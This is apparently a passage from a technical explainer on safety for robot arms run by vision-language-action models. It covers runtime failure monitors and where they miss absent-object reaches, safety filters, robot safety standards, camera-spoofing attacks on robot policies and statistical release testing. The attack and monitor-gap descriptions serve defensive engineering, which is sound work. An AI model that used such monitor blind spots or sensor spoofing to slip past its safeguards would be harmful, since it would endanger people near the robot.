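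Combining monitors catches more failures but weakens the limit on false alarms. In one test of ReAP with OpenVLA, the predictor and detector both raised an alarm in 41 of 75 failed rollouts, the predictor alone in 17 and the detector alone in 4, leaving 13 failures undetected. ReAP also raised alarms in 21 of 75 successful rollouts, or 28%. The researchers had set each threshold to allow a 15% false-alarm rate, so the combined rate could reach 30%.

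### Whether monitors catch absent-object actions

No study of these monitors seems to report testing them with the target object removed. The robot failures in the tests come mostly from attempts in which the object was present and the robot dropped it, missed it or got stuck. A high score on those tests doesn't show that a monitor would stop a robot from reaching for an object that isn't there.

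The closest evidence comes from two of SAFE's simulated examples, in which OpenVLA and a version of π0 missed their grasps but carried on to the placing stage. SAFE raised an alarm each time, so it can detect at least some cases of state hallucination, but in these examples the alarm came after the gripper had closed.

There may be little to detect before the gripper closes, because the arm can follow nearly the same path with or without the object. Zhou and colleagues also saw almost the same path when they kept the object in place but replaced the instruction with random letters. Hou and colleagues' measure of early trajectory similarity supports this too, but only weakly.

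Smooth, repetitive motion can lower a failure score. When Ma and colleagues trained FailureSpot only on signals from motion commands, it usually gave normal moments higher failure scores than failing ones in new tasks with π0 (ROC-AUC of 30.7% for single moments). They observed that π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which produces consistent commands.

A progress probe might have a similar weakness. If the policy continues as though it had grasped the butter, its activations may show the task advancing on schedule. Failures in renaming tests could be even harder to detect. If someone asks for marmalade and the arm smoothly delivers butter, the monitor may be unable to distinguish the rollout from a successful butter delivery.

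A monitor may also be able to learn to detect a missing object. In the STAR experiments, covering the object slightly changed π0.5's internal state, and a probe can use even a small change if it is consistent. But the monitor's training data would have to include rollouts with the object removed. Adding other kinds of false instruction may not be enough. Rajaprakash and colleagues added rollouts with instructions not to do the usual task, but this didn't improve failure detection.

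The monitor *ContactGuard* (2026) predicts the result of a grasp just before the gripper closes and aborts if the grasp is likely to fail. It first learns from unlabelled robot data how scenes change, then learns to recognise failure from a smaller set of labelled grasps. If that set includes grasps at empty air, *ContactGuard* might detect when a robot is about to grasp an object that is not there.

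*OGAM* (2026) measures the policy's attention to the objects named in the instruction, and stops the robot if the attention pattern differs from that of successful runs for long enough. This might catch a policy that ignores the requested object. But Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 can attend to an object's new position and still send the arm to the old one, an error that attention alone might not reveal.

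A maker can test a monitor by running it during the removal tests and counting how often it raises an alarm before the gripper closes. If the monitor does so in all of 59 independent removal runs, its miss rate under those conditions is below 5%, with 95% confidence. The maker also needs matching runs with the object present, because a monitor that always raises an alarm would pass the removal tests too.

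The tests should also include cases where the robot correctly abstains. A robot that stays still because the butter is missing makes no progress, and Ma and colleagues count idleness as a failure. The control software therefore has to signal to the monitor when the robot is abstaining, or the monitor may raise a false alarm.

### Checking the grip

Once a parallel gripper has closed, the distance between its two fingers can show whether it holds anything. The gripper's motor usually reports this distance. If a block of butter is 40 millimetres wide and the fingers stop 1 millimetre apart, the gripper has missed it. This check needs no neural network and takes almost no computing time.

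Checking the width between the gripper's fingers only works with a sensible expected width. Fingers that hold a tea towel or a sheet of paper may stop almost as close together as empty ones. A correct width also doesn't prove that the robot has the right object. If it is supposed to pick up butter, for example, a sponge can compress to the same width.

Motor current is a second clue because it rises when the fingers press against something. It also rises when empty fingers press against each other, so the software has to check the current together with the gap between the fingers. A rise while the gap is 40 millimetres suggests that the gripper is holding an object, whereas a rise at zero suggests that it is empty.

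After the lift, the robot can use weight to check whether it is holding the object. A 250-gram block of butter adds about 2.5 newtons to the load on the arm, which a force sensor at the wrist can measure if the arm is moving slowly enough. The load falls if the butter slips out on the way, so the robot can repeat this check until it reaches the destination. A teabag or a slice of cheese may be too light to detect.

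The studies of SAFE, Progress Probes, FailureSpot, ReAP and Hide-and-Seek don't include a grip check in their main comparisons. This is a pity, because such a check may well catch an empty gripper more reliably than a probe does, with almost no extra computation. It should stop the robot from moving an empty gripper to the basket or turning away from a hob whose knob it never held. It comes too late to prevent a collision during the reach, and it doesn't help with tasks that involve no grasp.

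### The time left before contact

An alarm is useful only if enough time remains to act on it. Suppose the arm is 40 centimetres from the place where the butter should be. The monitor may have to wait up to half a second for the policy's next computation, and ReAP's predictor takes 0.08 seconds including that computation. If the arm then brakes at 2 m/s², it covers a total distance of

$$d = v(t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{compute}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

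| | Arm at 0.5 m/s | Arm at 0.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| While waiting for the next computation | 25 cm | 5 cm |
| While computing the score | 4 cm | 0.8 cm |
| While braking | 6 cm | 0.3 cm |
| Left of the 40 cm | 5 cm | 34 cm |

At the higher speed, the evidence must become clear within the first tenth of a second of the reach. At the lower speed, the limit is more than three seconds, so moving slowly near people gives the monitor more time as well as reducing the force of a collision. ReAP's image detector can avoid most of the wait because it runs on new camera images without the policy and takes about 10 milliseconds. The faster arm would travel another 1.17 metres before the vision-language model that Park and colleagues tested produced a result.

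Most monitors need to watch much of the rollout before their scores rise high enough to raise an alarm, which is usually a bigger problem than computing time. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how many failures each monitor had caught at different points in simulated rollouts, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Monitor | After a quarter | After half | After three quarters | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
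| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, running total | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

Some of these failures had not begun at the earlier points, so the figures reflect when failures started as well as how long detection took. But a reach for a missing object is wrong from its first movement, and when fetching butter, for example, the gripper may well close before the halfway point.

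Liu and colleagues compared the timing of alarms with the start of each failure, which they estimated using another AI model. With OpenVLA, ReAP's alarms came before the failure by an average of 8.1% of the rollout's length, while alarms from SAFE's running-total version came an average of 5.0% after it. In a rollout of 535 steps at 20 commands a second, ReAP's lead would be about two seconds.

A detector can also catch failures early by chance if it raises alarms in most rollouts. In the same tests with π0, the Diff-DAgger method caught 59.4 of 60 failures on average, usually before they began. Its balanced accuracy was only 53.1%, which implies that it also raised alarms in about 93% of successful rollouts.

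How soon an alarm must come depends on the task. If a gripper closes on air above a clear counter, an alarm a second later is soon enough. If the robot is about to pour boiling water into a mug that isn't there, the alarm has to come before the kettle tilts. The maker can add a pause before the tilt for the robot to check its grip and look for the mug again.

### What to do after an alarm

A failure score doesn't identify what has gone wrong, so the robot's first response should be safe for many causes. An arm with an empty gripper can usually stop where it is, but one holding a full pan should slow down smoothly, keep the pan level and put it down on a clear surface. If a person is too close to the arm, it should be halted by a safety-rated stop that doesn't depend on the monitor producing the score.

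The arm may then need to retreat, since it often blocks the camera's view of the place it was reaching for. Retracing its path is a good choice if nobody has moved into it. After retreating, the robot can take new images, repeat the existence check and measure its grip.

Restarting the same policy from the same position would often produce the same false reach. A second attempt makes sense if something relevant has changed, such as the detected position of the butter or the camera angle. The software should also limit the number of attempts, or the arm could keep closing on air.

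Asking the owner after every alarm would soon become tiresome. If all the kitchen robot's 980 sound commands would succeed, a 5% false alarm rate would produce 49 false alarms a day. If the monitor also caught 64% of the 20 false-premise commands, as the progress probe did with ordinary failures, it would add about 13 correct alarms, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. If a second look resolved nine in ten of the false alarms, the owner would get about five needless questions a day.

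*Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a robot that looks for a requested object and can *defer*, which means ending the attempt without a grasp. It deferred correctly in all five trials in which the target was absent. With only five trials, the true success rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. The trials also tested a complete retrieval system rather than a monitor watching a VLA.

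The researchers also gave the robot false reports of problems. It recovered and completed the task in all five trials after a report of a failed grasp, but gave up in all five after a report that it had failed to reach a viewpoint, even though the object was there. Caution also made trials longer. They lasted 175 seconds on average when the target was absent, compared with 134 seconds when it was in plain view.

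The monitors have had less testing of this kind. In ReAP's real-robot trials, the software recorded each alarm and let the arm continue, so that the researchers could compare several monitors on the same motions. Ma and colleagues leave intervention and recovery to future work. A robot maker therefore has to test the alarm and the response together, because stopping the arm can create a new hazard and retracting it can knock over something behind it.

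## Independent sensors and limits on force and speed

The Volvo in the Tempe crash had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that did not depend on Uber's software, but Uber had switched it off. A robot needs a similar backup in case its detector reports a mug that isn't there, the policy starts to pour and the learned monitor misses the error. Such a backup is called a *protective function*, a safety-rated stop or limit that works independently of the learned model. It might cap the arm's speed or stop the arm when it presses too hard on something.

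### A simple controller that can override the model

The Simplex architecture is a long-established design with three parts, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains. A high-performance controller does the normal work, and a high-assurance controller keeps the system safe, even if it performs worse. A decision module switches to the high-assurance controller when the high-performance controller's actions may be unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable. In the kitchen, the VLA would be the high-performance controller. The high-assurance controller might be a short program that slows the arm and holds it still, keeping the gripper level.

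According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), the main attraction of such designs is that a maker could retrain or replace the VLA without repeating the safety argument, which rests on the gate that admits or rejects each action. The paper also warns that a widely used way of certifying these systems breaks this separation between the safety argument and the VLA.

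The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. If the arm needs 6 centimetres to brake and is 3 centimetres from a glass, no backup can prevent the collision. The states from which the backup can still reach safety form its *region of attraction*. If engineers can certify only part of that region, the module will sometimes switch when the VLA would have done no harm.

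*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by calculating the regions while the robot runs and switching between several backups. The design, for mobile robots that follow a path, maintained safety under injected faults. It also shielded a main controller that had learned by imitating demonstrations, as many VLAs do. Following a path is much simpler than working in a kitchen, though. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for systems built on large general-purpose networks, but as part of a research agenda. The measured results for VLAs come from another kind of override, which adjusts each command instead of switching controllers.

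### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, $h$, measures how far the robot is from a forbidden state. It is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. The closer the robot gets, the more slowly it may continue. If the policy's command breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't.

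Suppose a gripper moves straight towards a glass and must stay 5 centimetres away from it. If $x$ is the distance to the glass in metres, then $h = x - 0.05$. When the gripper approaches at speed $v$, $h$ shrinks at that same speed, so the rule becomes

$$v \le \alpha(x - 0.05).$$

With $\alpha$ at 2 per second, the gripper may move at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 30 centimetres away, 0.2 m/s at 15 centimetres and not at all at 5 centimetres. If the policy always commands 0.5 m/s, the gripper moves at that speed until it is 30 centimetres away, and the filter then slows it to a stop. This requires braking at no more than 1 m/s², within the 2 m/s² assumed earlier for the kitchen arm. With $\alpha$ at 10, the arm could keep its full speed until it was 10 centimetres away, but it would then have to brake at 5 m/s², which it can't do.

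The mathematics also assumes that the filter has the right position for the glass. If the filter's estimate is 8 centimetres too far away, the gripper hits the glass at about 6 centimetres per second while the filter still calculates a positive $h$.

### What the filters achieve on VLAs

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added such a filter, AEGIS, to π0.5. A vision-language model identifies the most critical obstacle, a detector finds it in the image, and depth measurements give its position. The software then encloses the obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids and keeps the ellipsoids apart. The researchers tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO they created with obstacles near the target or in the arm's way.

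*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the method to the wrist and forearm and tracks obstacles as they move. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter called KNOWS, which also tracks moving obstacles but protects only the gripper. The table shows results for π0.5 in simulation.

| Filter | Obstacles | Rollouts with a collision, without and with the filter | Tasks completed, without and with the filter |
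|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Fixed | 82.9% and 31.1% | 57.8% and 67.5% |
| Agarwal's shield | Moving in five of six conditions | 65.6% and 27.3% | 62.9% and 61.4% |
| KNOWS | Moving | 76.3% and 26.9% | 69.4% and 69.1% |

The rows come from different scenes and count collisions differently. Agarwal counts a rollout as a collision if the obstacle moves more than a millimetre from where it should be, which includes very light disturbances. The shield reduced the share of rollouts in which the robot touched the obstacle from 53.9% to 13.2%. On a small physical arm, Agarwal recorded contact in 11 of 16 attempts without the shield and 3 of 16 with it, while the number of completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

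These are large improvements for filters that need no retraining and add only milliseconds of computing. But a backup that still allows a collision in a quarter of rollouts is far too unreliable to be the last protection for a person at the counter. Hu and colleagues prove that their filter prevents every collision between the gripper and the obstacle if it identifies the obstacle correctly and encloses it completely. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to cases where the filter didn't do this, and some to parts of the arm that it doesn't cover. In one condition, the vision-language model named the wrong object in six of Agarwal's 624 rollouts, and the shield guarded that object instead.

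The filters also differ in what they do when no command is permitted. KNOWS stops the arm, whereas Agarwal's shield carries out the policy's original command and records the event. Carrying out that command may be acceptable in an experiment, but a protective function shouldn't let a forbidden command through because it has no permitted alternative.

Filtering can make the policy's next decision worse. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can take the arm to heights that were rare in the training data, where the policy may behave erratically. In Agarwal's tests with fixed obstacles, the share of rollouts that avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when the filter guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm.

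### What robot standards require

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, received a new edition in February 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, it requires a robot application to have an emergency stop and a protective stop triggered by protective devices. The application must also have a reduced-speed function that limits motion to 250 millimetres per second, half the kitchen arm's usual speed. Since September 2026, makers in the European Union who follow the standard are presumed to meet the legal safety requirements it covers.

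The standard also sets how reliable each function has to be, using the *performance levels* of ISO 13849. These run from PL a to PL e, and each covers a range of probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour. The default is PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop and reduced speed, but a designer can choose another level after a more thorough risk assessment. PL d means a probability below one in a million per hour. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* gives a limit of $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour for one accepted alternative, or one dangerous failure in about 258 years of continuous operation.

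One of the two main ways to automatically protect people who work close to a robot is *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot slows or stops before a person can reach it. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving towards them at 0.5 m/s. If the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s², the system has to trigger a stop when they are still about 67 centimetres apart. In a kitchen where people stand at the same counter as the robot, the arm would hardly ever move.

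*Power and force limiting* instead allows contact but keeps it mild enough to avoid injury. The standard has separate limits for a body part that the robot pushes away and one that it clamps against something. A simple model treats the hand as a spring:

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_r m_h}{m_r + m_h}.$$

Here $F$ is the peak force, $k$ the stiffness of the hand, $m_r$ the effective mass of the moving arm and $m_h$ the mass of the hand. With an arm of 5 kilograms, a hand of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s strikes a free hand with about 100 newtons. If the hand is flat against the counter, it can't move away, so $\mu$ becomes the arm's full mass and the force rises to about 306 newtons, not counting any push from the motors. Halving the speed halves both forces.

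The standard limits pressure as well as force. The pressure limit matters most for sharp edges, since a robot holding a kitchen knife could cut someone with very little force. The easiest protection is not to let the robot hold knives.

This standard does not cover the kitchen robot. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, excludes household products and service robots that the public can reach. Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. The final draft of its new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers speed control, sensing of the surroundings and emergency interventions.

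### Why a learned model is hard to qualify

A maker might want to use a neural network that recognises people as a protective function, since it could stop the arm for a person but not for a cat. The maker would need about 6.8 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the network's rate of such failures is below $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. A thousand robots running day and night would take about nine months to accumulate those hours. If the maker then retrained the network, those hours would not be direct evidence about the new version.

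The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because such failure rates mainly describe hardware that breaks at random. A network's mistakes are systematic. If it misses a hand in an oven glove, it may miss the same hand every time, and a second computer running the same network would miss it too. Engineers guard against systematic errors in conventional safety software by checking the code against a precise specification. This is easy for a rule such as "stop if the contact force exceeds the limit", but nobody can specify hand detection that precisely, because they would have to describe every image that contains a hand.

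NVIDIA has announced a safety platform for robots, and Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is using it in a system that detects people. A narrow detector like this is a more realistic candidate for a safety function than a VLA because its task is fixed and its errors are easier to count. The force limit should still work when the detector misses someone.

### When stopping is dangerous

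Stopping is safe for most robot arms, but an arm carrying a pan of soup can spill it by stopping hard. While a pan slows at 2 m/s², the surface of the soup tilts by about 11 degrees, so in a pan 24 centimetres wide it rises about 2.4 centimetres at the front edge, and the first wave can go higher. Braking at 0.5 m/s² reduces the rise to 0.6 centimetres, but the arm then needs 25 centimetres to stop from 0.5 m/s instead of about 6. The gentler stop is therefore less likely to spill soup on a person in front of the arm, but more likely to hit them with the pan. The robot can avoid this trade-off by carrying soup slowly, since at 0.1 m/s even the gentler stop takes only 1 centimetre.

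If the gripper needs power to hold on, cutting the power can make it drop what it is holding. According to IBF Solutions, the new ISO 10218 requires a safety function that prevents the robot from accidentally releasing its load during a normal stop, such as at the end of a shift. A gripper that stays closed without power would also prevent the kitchen robot from dropping things in an emergency, but it could keep a person's finger trapped.

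Humanoids need power to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that an emergency stop that immediately cuts power to a walking humanoid may do more harm than the hazard that prompted it. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) puts the average weight of current humanoids at 66 kilograms and notes that a falling one could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person.

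Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes adding an external safety controller to the company's Digit robot, which fell when communication with that controller failed. The company then put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting the power. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety computer provides functions at PL d, a rating of how reliably those functions work that doesn't cover whether Digit chooses the right box.

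No published ISO safety standard yet covers self-balancing robots in industry. The draft ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, had reached committee review by June 2026. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so it may be published in 2028. It will not cover use in homes or loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acid.

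*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a Xinhua news report, describes nine mandatory national standards that China's industry ministry separately proposed on 2 December. They include standards for the mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design of humanoids. The ministry is still asking for comments on whether to begin these projects, so manufacturers don't yet have to meet any requirements under them.

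### What limits on motion cannot detect

The kitchen robot can pour boiling water where the mug should be without violating any protective limit. If it lifts the kettle at 0.1 m/s and keeps clear of every person and object, it stays below the speed limit and keeps every barrier function positive. It also stays within these limits when it turns its empty gripper in the air and leaves the gas on. Protective functions enforce the limits that engineers gave them, and none of these limits depends on whether the object the robot is acting on is there.

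The three studies of filters don't address this problem, because they keep the target in the scene and measure whether the arm hits something else. In a removal test, the arm usually moves through empty space, so there would be no collision for a filter to prevent. If someone's hand is where the target used to be, a force limit reduces the injury but doesn't stop the arm from reaching there.

A filter can also cause a false action. If steam looks like an obstacle, a barrier function may make the robot move a full pan sideways to avoid it. For a robot carrying hot food, slowing along the planned path may be safer than letting the filter change the path.

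For a few dangerous actions, a maker can add a separate interlock that checks whether the object is there. For example, the robot might pour only over a marked pad that weighs whatever stands on it, and simple electronics could stop the robot from tilting the kettle if the pad is empty. This works regardless of what the VLA has inferred from the image. However, it restricts the robot to one pouring place, and it would still allow the robot to pour if the pad held a jar of sugar that weighed as much as a mug.

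### Sensors that fail in different ways

The pad is useful because a picture that fools the camera doesn't add any weight. In general, if $A$ and $B$ are two checks, the chance that both wrongly accept a missing mug is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ wrong}) = P(A \text{ wrong}) \times P(B \text{ wrong} \mid A \text{ wrong}).$$

Suppose each check is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases, or about 18 times a year for the kitchen robot, which gets 20 false-premise commands a day. If the second check repeats four out of five of the first one's errors, both are wrong in 4% of cases, or about 292 times a year.

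Adding a second camera that feeds the same network may well leave most errors uncorrected. The ​second camera might show what a toaster hides from the first, but if the network mistakes a mug printed on a tea towel for a real one, it could easily make the same mistake from the second view. Two different networks can also make the same errors if they were trained on similar photographs. The table shows how some other sensors might respond.

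| Situation | Second camera, same network | Depth sensor | Weighing pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mug printed on a tea towel | Probably finds a mug | Finds a flat surface | Finds too little weight |
| A clear glass mug | May miss it too | May miss it, because light passes through | Registers it |
| Thick steam above the counter | Probably has trouble too | May also fail | Works normally |
| A sugar jar in the mug's place | May recognise the jar | May accept a similar shape | Accepts a similar weight |

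Depth sensors differ in how independent they are of the main camera. Some emit light and measure its return, while others calculate depth from two ordinary images and can fail in the same glare. A network that estimates depth from a single photograph is even less independent. Touch is a good way to check whether the gripper is holding something, but only after the robot has reached for it.

Existing filters often share parts with the policy they are meant to correct. On Agarwal's physical arm, one external camera supplied both the policy and the shield, although only the shield used its depth data. If someone blocked that camera, both would lose their main view of the scene.

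KNOWS depends even more closely on the policy. It uses the policy's attention to infer which object the arm is approaching, then removes that object from the list of obstacles so that the arm can grasp it. Park and colleagues found that one of the network's many attention units was enough, and reading it takes 0.8 milliseconds. If the attention doesn't clearly favor one object, the filter treats them all as obstacles. But if the butter is missing and the policy steers the arm toward a wine glass, the filter may identify the glass as the target and let the arm hit it. Retraining the VLA could also change what that attention unit does, so the maker would have to test the filter again.

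The software should let the robot pour only if both sensors detect a mug. If each sensor independently misses 5% of real mugs, the robot will wrongly refuse to pour about 10% of the time when a mug is there. The robot should stop if either sensor detects a person.

### Deliberate phantoms

Ordinary tests rarely show whether two checks are independent, because the first check may fail too seldom to reveal how the second behaves during those failures. A tester can create a phantom to make the first check fail on purpose, then measure the second factor in the formula directly. If the depth sensor correctly rejects the phantom in all of 100 independent trials, it shares less than about 3% of such errors, with 95% confidence.

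*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) showed that a projected image of a pedestrian could make a Tesla brake, and that a projected road sign could make another driver-assistance system give false notifications. The paper's defence uses four small networks to judge whether an object's light, surroundings, surface and apparent depth look real. In the paper's tests, it caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting a real object. However, it relies on the same camera, so it is less independent than a sensor that measures something else. The Tesla also had radar, but an independent sensor helps only if the software acts when the sensors disagree. It would be dangerous for the software to ignore a pedestrian whenever the radar finds nothing.

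In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied eight ways of interfering with the sensors of VLAs, six aimed at cameras and two at microphones. They simulated each one and then tried it on a real arm with two cameras of the same model. Without interference, four VLAs successfully moved a block in 33 of 40 attempts. Under the six kinds of camera interference, they succeeded in 12 of 240. The failures included dropped objects, collisions, grasps of the wrong object and erratic movement.

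One of these results was hard to predict from the simulation. At the strongest simulated setting, projected light lowered π0's average success only from 94.2% to 91.2%, but on the real arm π0 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts. Lu and colleagues describe the physical and simulated results as strongly aligned, which is hard to reconcile with this case. They also suggest that π0 and π0-FAST resisted interference in simulation partly because they had memorised which scenes, instructions and actions go together. If so, that resistance is as misleading as a high score on a recolouring test.

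The defence was to train the models with some disturbed images. In simulation, this lowered average success on undisturbed tasks by less than 3 percentage points for three of the models and left π0-FAST's almost unchanged. OpenVLA's success against some kinds of interference rose by more than 60 points in one set of tasks, but its average success against projected light of medium strength rose only from 42.5% to 45.2%. The training used the same six kinds of camera interference as the tests, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against a new kind.

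Lu and colleagues measured whether the robot completed its task, which doesn't show how often it reached for an object that wasn't there or whether a depth sensor would have caught the error. A maker can start testing this with the harmless printed tea towel, keeping the kettle empty and people out of reach, and record each sensor's output separately. But this test covers only errors that start in the image. If the arm moves to where the butter was in training, both sensors may correctly show the butter elsewhere, so the software still has to check where the motion will end.

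## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to switch the actuators on

Even with every check in place, a robot will sometimes act on something that isn't there. Before switching on the motors in somebody's home, the robot's maker has to decide what rate of these errors is acceptable and whether the tests show that the robot stays below it.

### How many false actions are tolerable

An *acceptance criterion* is the highest acceptable rate of a particular harm. ISO 21448 requires one, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ways to justify it. A maker can reduce the risk as far as reasonably possible, match a system that people already accept, show that the product prevents more harm than it causes, or compare the added risk with natural mortality.

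In the standard's own example, false emergency braking must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this limit is stricter than necessary because not every false braking leads to a collision, but also too lenient because emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision.

Engineers can make the criterion more exact by working backwards from the harm to the error. Suppose the kitchen robot's maker accepts one scald a year among 1,000 robots. The earlier hazard estimate assumed that a hand is in the way in one pour out of 50, so each robot may pour boiling water into a missing mug

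$$\frac{0.001 \text{ scalds a year}}{0.02 \text{ scalds per pour}} = 0.05 \text{ times a year},$$

or once in 20 years. If somebody asks for such a pour once a day, the robot may get it wrong at most once in 7,300 commands. A gripper that closes on air above an empty counter hurts nobody, so the maker can tolerate that error far more often. Each hazard needs its own criterion.

Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer sets these figures within legal limits. The procedure ends with a recommendation on release, and the person who accepts it shouldn't also be responsible for the launch date. Owners can reasonably choose how many needless refusals to tolerate, but a guest at the counter hasn't agreed to any risk of scalding.

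### What the checks add up to

The kitchen robot gets 980 valid commands a day and 20 that name an absent object. We assume for illustration that its existence check catches 95% of the commands naming absent objects and wrongly refuses 2% of the valid ones, and that a runtime monitor stops 80% of the false reaches that get past the check. No experiment has measured these rates together on one robot.

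The check correctly refuses 19 commands a day and misses one. It also refuses about 20 valid commands, so roughly half its refusals are wrong. An owner who notices this may start to override every refusal, including the correct ones. The false refusal rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.2% for nine in ten refusals to be right.

A robot without any checks would make 7,300 false reaches a year. Checks that miss one a day reduce this to 365, and adding the monitor reduces it to 73, but the monitor's false alarms cause more needless interruptions.

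The figure of 73 holds only if the monitor's errors are independent of the check's. Suppose that 18 of the 20 absent-object commands are easy cases with a bare counter, and two are hard cases, such as a mug printed on a tea towel. The check catches all the easy cases and half of the hard ones, which is still 95% overall. The monitor catches 88% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones, which is still 80% overall. But only hard cases get past the check, and the monitor stops one in ten of those, so about 329 false reaches a year remain instead of 73.

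The maker should therefore measure the monitor on the runs that the check missed. If the check misses 5% of runs with absent objects, about 1,200 such runs would supply 60 misses.

Whether 73 false reaches a year are acceptable depends on what the arm is doing. If one absent-object command in 20 is a request to pour boiling water, the robot would pour into a missing mug about 3.7 times a year, which is 73 times the limit of 0.05 a year. On these figures, the maker could let the robot fetch butter but not pour boiling water.

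### The rule of three

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a robot fails with probability $p$ in each trial, its chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

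This is the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Failure rate the test should rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 200 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 7,300 | 22,000 | 110 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days |

The approximation is very good. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives about 2,995 trials for a failure rate of one in 1,000. For a rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives roughly three billion program runs, more than any robot arm could perform.

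Three hundred trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 1%. If each robot is asked once a day to pour into a missing mug, that rate would mean up to 3.7 wrong pours per robot a year. With 10,000 robots, as many as 730 people a year could be scalded, while the criterion allows ten.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. The document study warns that treating several invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials can badly understate the uncertainty, and so can treating 300 trials in a few kitchens as independent. If all trials in the same kitchen have the same outcome, 300 trials without a failure across ten kitchens amount to only ten trials, and the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

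The trials must also resemble real use. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), developers' existing test cases often don't follow the distribution the system will meet in operation. For example, a tester who always removes the mug from a tidy counter learns little about how the robot will behave at a cluttered one.

Betschinske and colleagues explain that when a robot fails, the maker modifies it and starts a new test, because simply adding trials to the failed test would raise the chance of approving a bad robot. A good robot can also fail the test, since one that fails only once in 1,000 trials on average still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. If the maker decides in advance to run about 475 trials and allow one failure, the test supports the same 1% limit, and the good robot fails it only about 8% of the time.

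*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) also accounts for the possibility that a maker tunes a system until it passes. The kitchen robot's maker could do this most easily by raising the detector's threshold until the robot refuses nearly every command. The maker should therefore fix every threshold before the test, use new scenes, and include valid commands to count false refusals.

### How far simulation can supply the trials

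A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight, but its failure rate may differ from the real robot's. Most studies test a policy in only 20 to 40 real trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their method, SureSim, runs some trials both on the robot and in simulation, and uses the differences to correct a much larger set of simulated runs:

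$$\text{estimate} = \text{average of the simulated results} + \text{average of (real} - \text{simulated) in the pairs}.$$

Suppose the simulated robot reaches for the missing butter in 10% of a large set of runs. In 60 paired runs, the real robot does so 12 times and the simulated one 9 times. The real robot's rate is 5 percentage points higher, and adding that to the 10% gives a corrected estimate of 15%.

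Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a real arm that picked up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items. It needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials for an equally precise result when the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59 or 0.72. In a third experiment the correlation was about −0.05, and the simulations didn't help.

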